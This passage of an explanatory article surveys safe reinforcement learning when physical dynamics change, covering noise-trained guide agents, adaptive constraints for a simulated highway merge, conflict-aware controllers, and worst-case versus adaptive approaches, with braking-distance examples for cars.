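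A simpler filter with fixed rules often made matters worse. It gave large insulin doses when glucose was high, which pushed glucose too low, then recommended food, which pushed it back up. A fixed braking rule could cause similar swings on a slippery road.

A policy can satisfy its constraint on the system it trained with and violate it on another that responds differently, and this should hold for vehicles too. The size of the gap won't carry over, because a ten-point difference in time in range can't be converted into a collision rate. Training on a single patient is also a severe test, and driving simulators can easily vary the physics during training.

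The filter's success is even harder to transfer. Glucose changes over minutes and hours, and a patient who drifts out of range can usually return to it. The filter can also recommend carbohydrates in an emergency. A car with weak brakes has a second or two to respond, may have no emergency action left, and cannot undo a collision.

### Training with unreliable controls

An agent can also prepare for new physics before encountering them. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train a *guide* in a simulator where accidents do no harm. The guide has no task. It is rewarded for moving around, but must keep unsafe behaviour within a set limit. The guide then helps a second agent, the *student*, learn the real task in a place where accidents matter. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) introduced this arrangement,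 and Zubia and colleagues add disturbances to the guide's training.

The simplest version mixes random noise into each of the guide's actions. In another, an adversary chooses the disturbance that raises cost the most. If the adversary controls 29% of the action and releases the brake, a car that normally brakes at 8 metres per second squared slows at only 5.7, and its stopping distance from 10 metres per second grows from 6.25 to 8.8 metres. The guide therefore learns to leave more room, although the friction is unchanged.

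A theorem states that a guide is safe in its new environment if it is safe under all dynamics within a large enough distance of the training dynamics. This is almost true by definition. It is difficult to know how much noise a given change in friction requires, and Zubia and colleagues say that a formula exists only for special cases.

They therefore measured the effect. They set the mass and friction of a Point robot to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their training values, in 64 combinations, and recorded each guide's cost in the worst one:

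| Room | Cost budget | No noise | Noise 0.23 | Noise 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hazard | 5 | 805 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 hazards | 8 | 863 | 91 | 96 |
| 8 hazards and 8 vases | 25 | 537 | 286 | 859 |

Noise solved the problem in the simplest room. In the second room, it cut the worst cost by almost 90%, but that cost was still more than ten times the limit. In the most cluttered room, the stronger noise increased the worst cost. Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides and warn against using the figures to pick the best amount of noise.

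When the student starts learning, it controls the robot until the first violation of the episode, and then the guide takes over, so the guide cannot prevent that violation. Even so, a student with a noise-trained guide was safe almost from the start in the second room, where the robot had 1.5 times its usual weight and half the friction. A student with an ordinary guide did much worse.

However, a robust guide does not always teach its student well. A guide that stands still is safe under almost any physics, but the student learns nothing from it. One guide that was safe under all 64 combinations gave its student very little protection in the worst of them.

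### Constraints that change with conditions

Instead of changing the policy, a designer can change the constraint. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, does this for a simulated car that merges onto a highway. His system, LILAC+, forecasts the driving conditions and uses three kinds of adjustment:

- It requires larger gaps and a longer time to collision when it expects difficult conditions.
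- It tightens these limits further if conditions seem likely to change faster than the system can adapt.
- It divides the remaining cost budget by the number of steps left, then reduces each step's share when it predicts more risk.

With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, each step may normally use 0.1. If predicted risk doubles the divisor to 200, each step may use only 0.05.

The experiment varied traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise, but not the car's own physics. These are averages from 30 runs under strong changes:

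| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints achieved 98% of the total reduction in violations. Adaptive constraints then removed two thirds of the remaining violations but reduced the reward by 8%. With adaptive constraints, the car had less clearance on average than with fixed ones, which suggests that it kept its distance at more useful moments.

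But the system read the current conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to work out from its sensors that the traffic had become more aggressive, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that a wrong estimate could produce the wrong constraints.

### When the demands cannot all be met

New conditions can make it impossible to meet all the original demands at once. Suppose a car must drive at 10 metres per second and must always be able to stop within the road it can see. At a blind bend it can see 8 metres ahead. On a dry road it needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it can meet both demands. On a wet road it needs 12.5 metres, so it must either slow to 8 metres per second, where it can still stop in time, or keep its speed and risk hitting a stopped car at 6 metres per second.

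Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares (2022), in *Conflict-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a two-layer controller for such cases. The lower layer is a reinforcement learning controller that operates the vehicle. The higher layer acts less often and checks for upcoming conflicts between the demands. When it finds one, it can change the weight given to each performance goal and can also move the safety boundaries. It then passes the revised demands to the lower layer. The researchers claim that this guarantees safety and keeps the problem solvable. They support the claim with one simulation example, which illustrates the idea but does not show that it works on many kinds of road.

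The guarantee also means less if the controller can move the boundary that defines safety. At the blind bend, the car should be free to reduce its target speed. Accepting a crash at 6 metres per second is different, because it puts the risk on the people in the stopped car, who have no say in it.

Tomashevskiy keeps safety goals such as avoiding collisions fixed and changes only the numerical limits that implement them. Software can reasonably raise the required gap from 6.25 to 12.5 metres on a wet road by itself, because the change preserves the goal of being able to stop. Giving up a goal should require a rule that a public authority has approved in advance, since nobody can consult a regulator in the last second before a bend. The car should record each use of that rule. If a crash is unavoidable, the car has to violate some requirement, and the same rule should set the order in which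 it gives requirements up.

### Preparing for the worst or adapting later

At the blind bend, a car that always assumes wet brakes drives at 8 metres per second, though with dry brakes it could safely drive at 11.3. It therefore drives 29% slower than it needs to on every dry day. If the designer also wants to cover ice, where braking might fall to 1 metre per second squared, the limit drops to 4 metres per second. Zubia and colleagues note that if the range of possible physics is too wide, there may be no policy that is safe across all of it.

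A car that adapts can take the bend at 11.3 metres per second when the road is dry. The first time the road is wet, it needs 16 metres to stop but can see only 8 metres ahead. Adapting lets it drive faster on dry days, but after each change in conditions it is in danger until it has braked often enough to detect the change.

Training methods differ in how well they cover the worst case. *Domain randomization* varies the physics at random during training, but an agent can then meet a limit on average cost and still crash on wet roads, just as it can still crash at rare blind junctions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes randomization as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour, and methods with worst-case proofs as hard to scale. It proposes a pessimistic form of randomization to get the benefits of both. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness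 Guarantees* instead constructs imaginary worst-case outcomes from ordinary training data, so the agent does not have to collect data under dangerous physics.

Adaptive shielding adapts to new physics by changing only a few weights and needs little new data, but its networks must already cover the new physics reasonably well. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* retrains the policy for each new task and claims to satisfy the constraints at every step. Kwon, Lamp and Feng object that such retraining often needs many interactions and may break safety constraints in the process.

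The experiments do not show which approach is better for a vehicle, because Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues did not compare their filter with a policy trained for the worst case, and Zubia and colleagues did not compare their guides with an adaptive filter. A car could also combine the two approaches. It could start each trip at 8 metres per second, test its brakes on an empty stretch of road, and speed up only if they respond well. This would add a little time to trips on dry days, and it would not protect the car from a patch of ice round the next bend.
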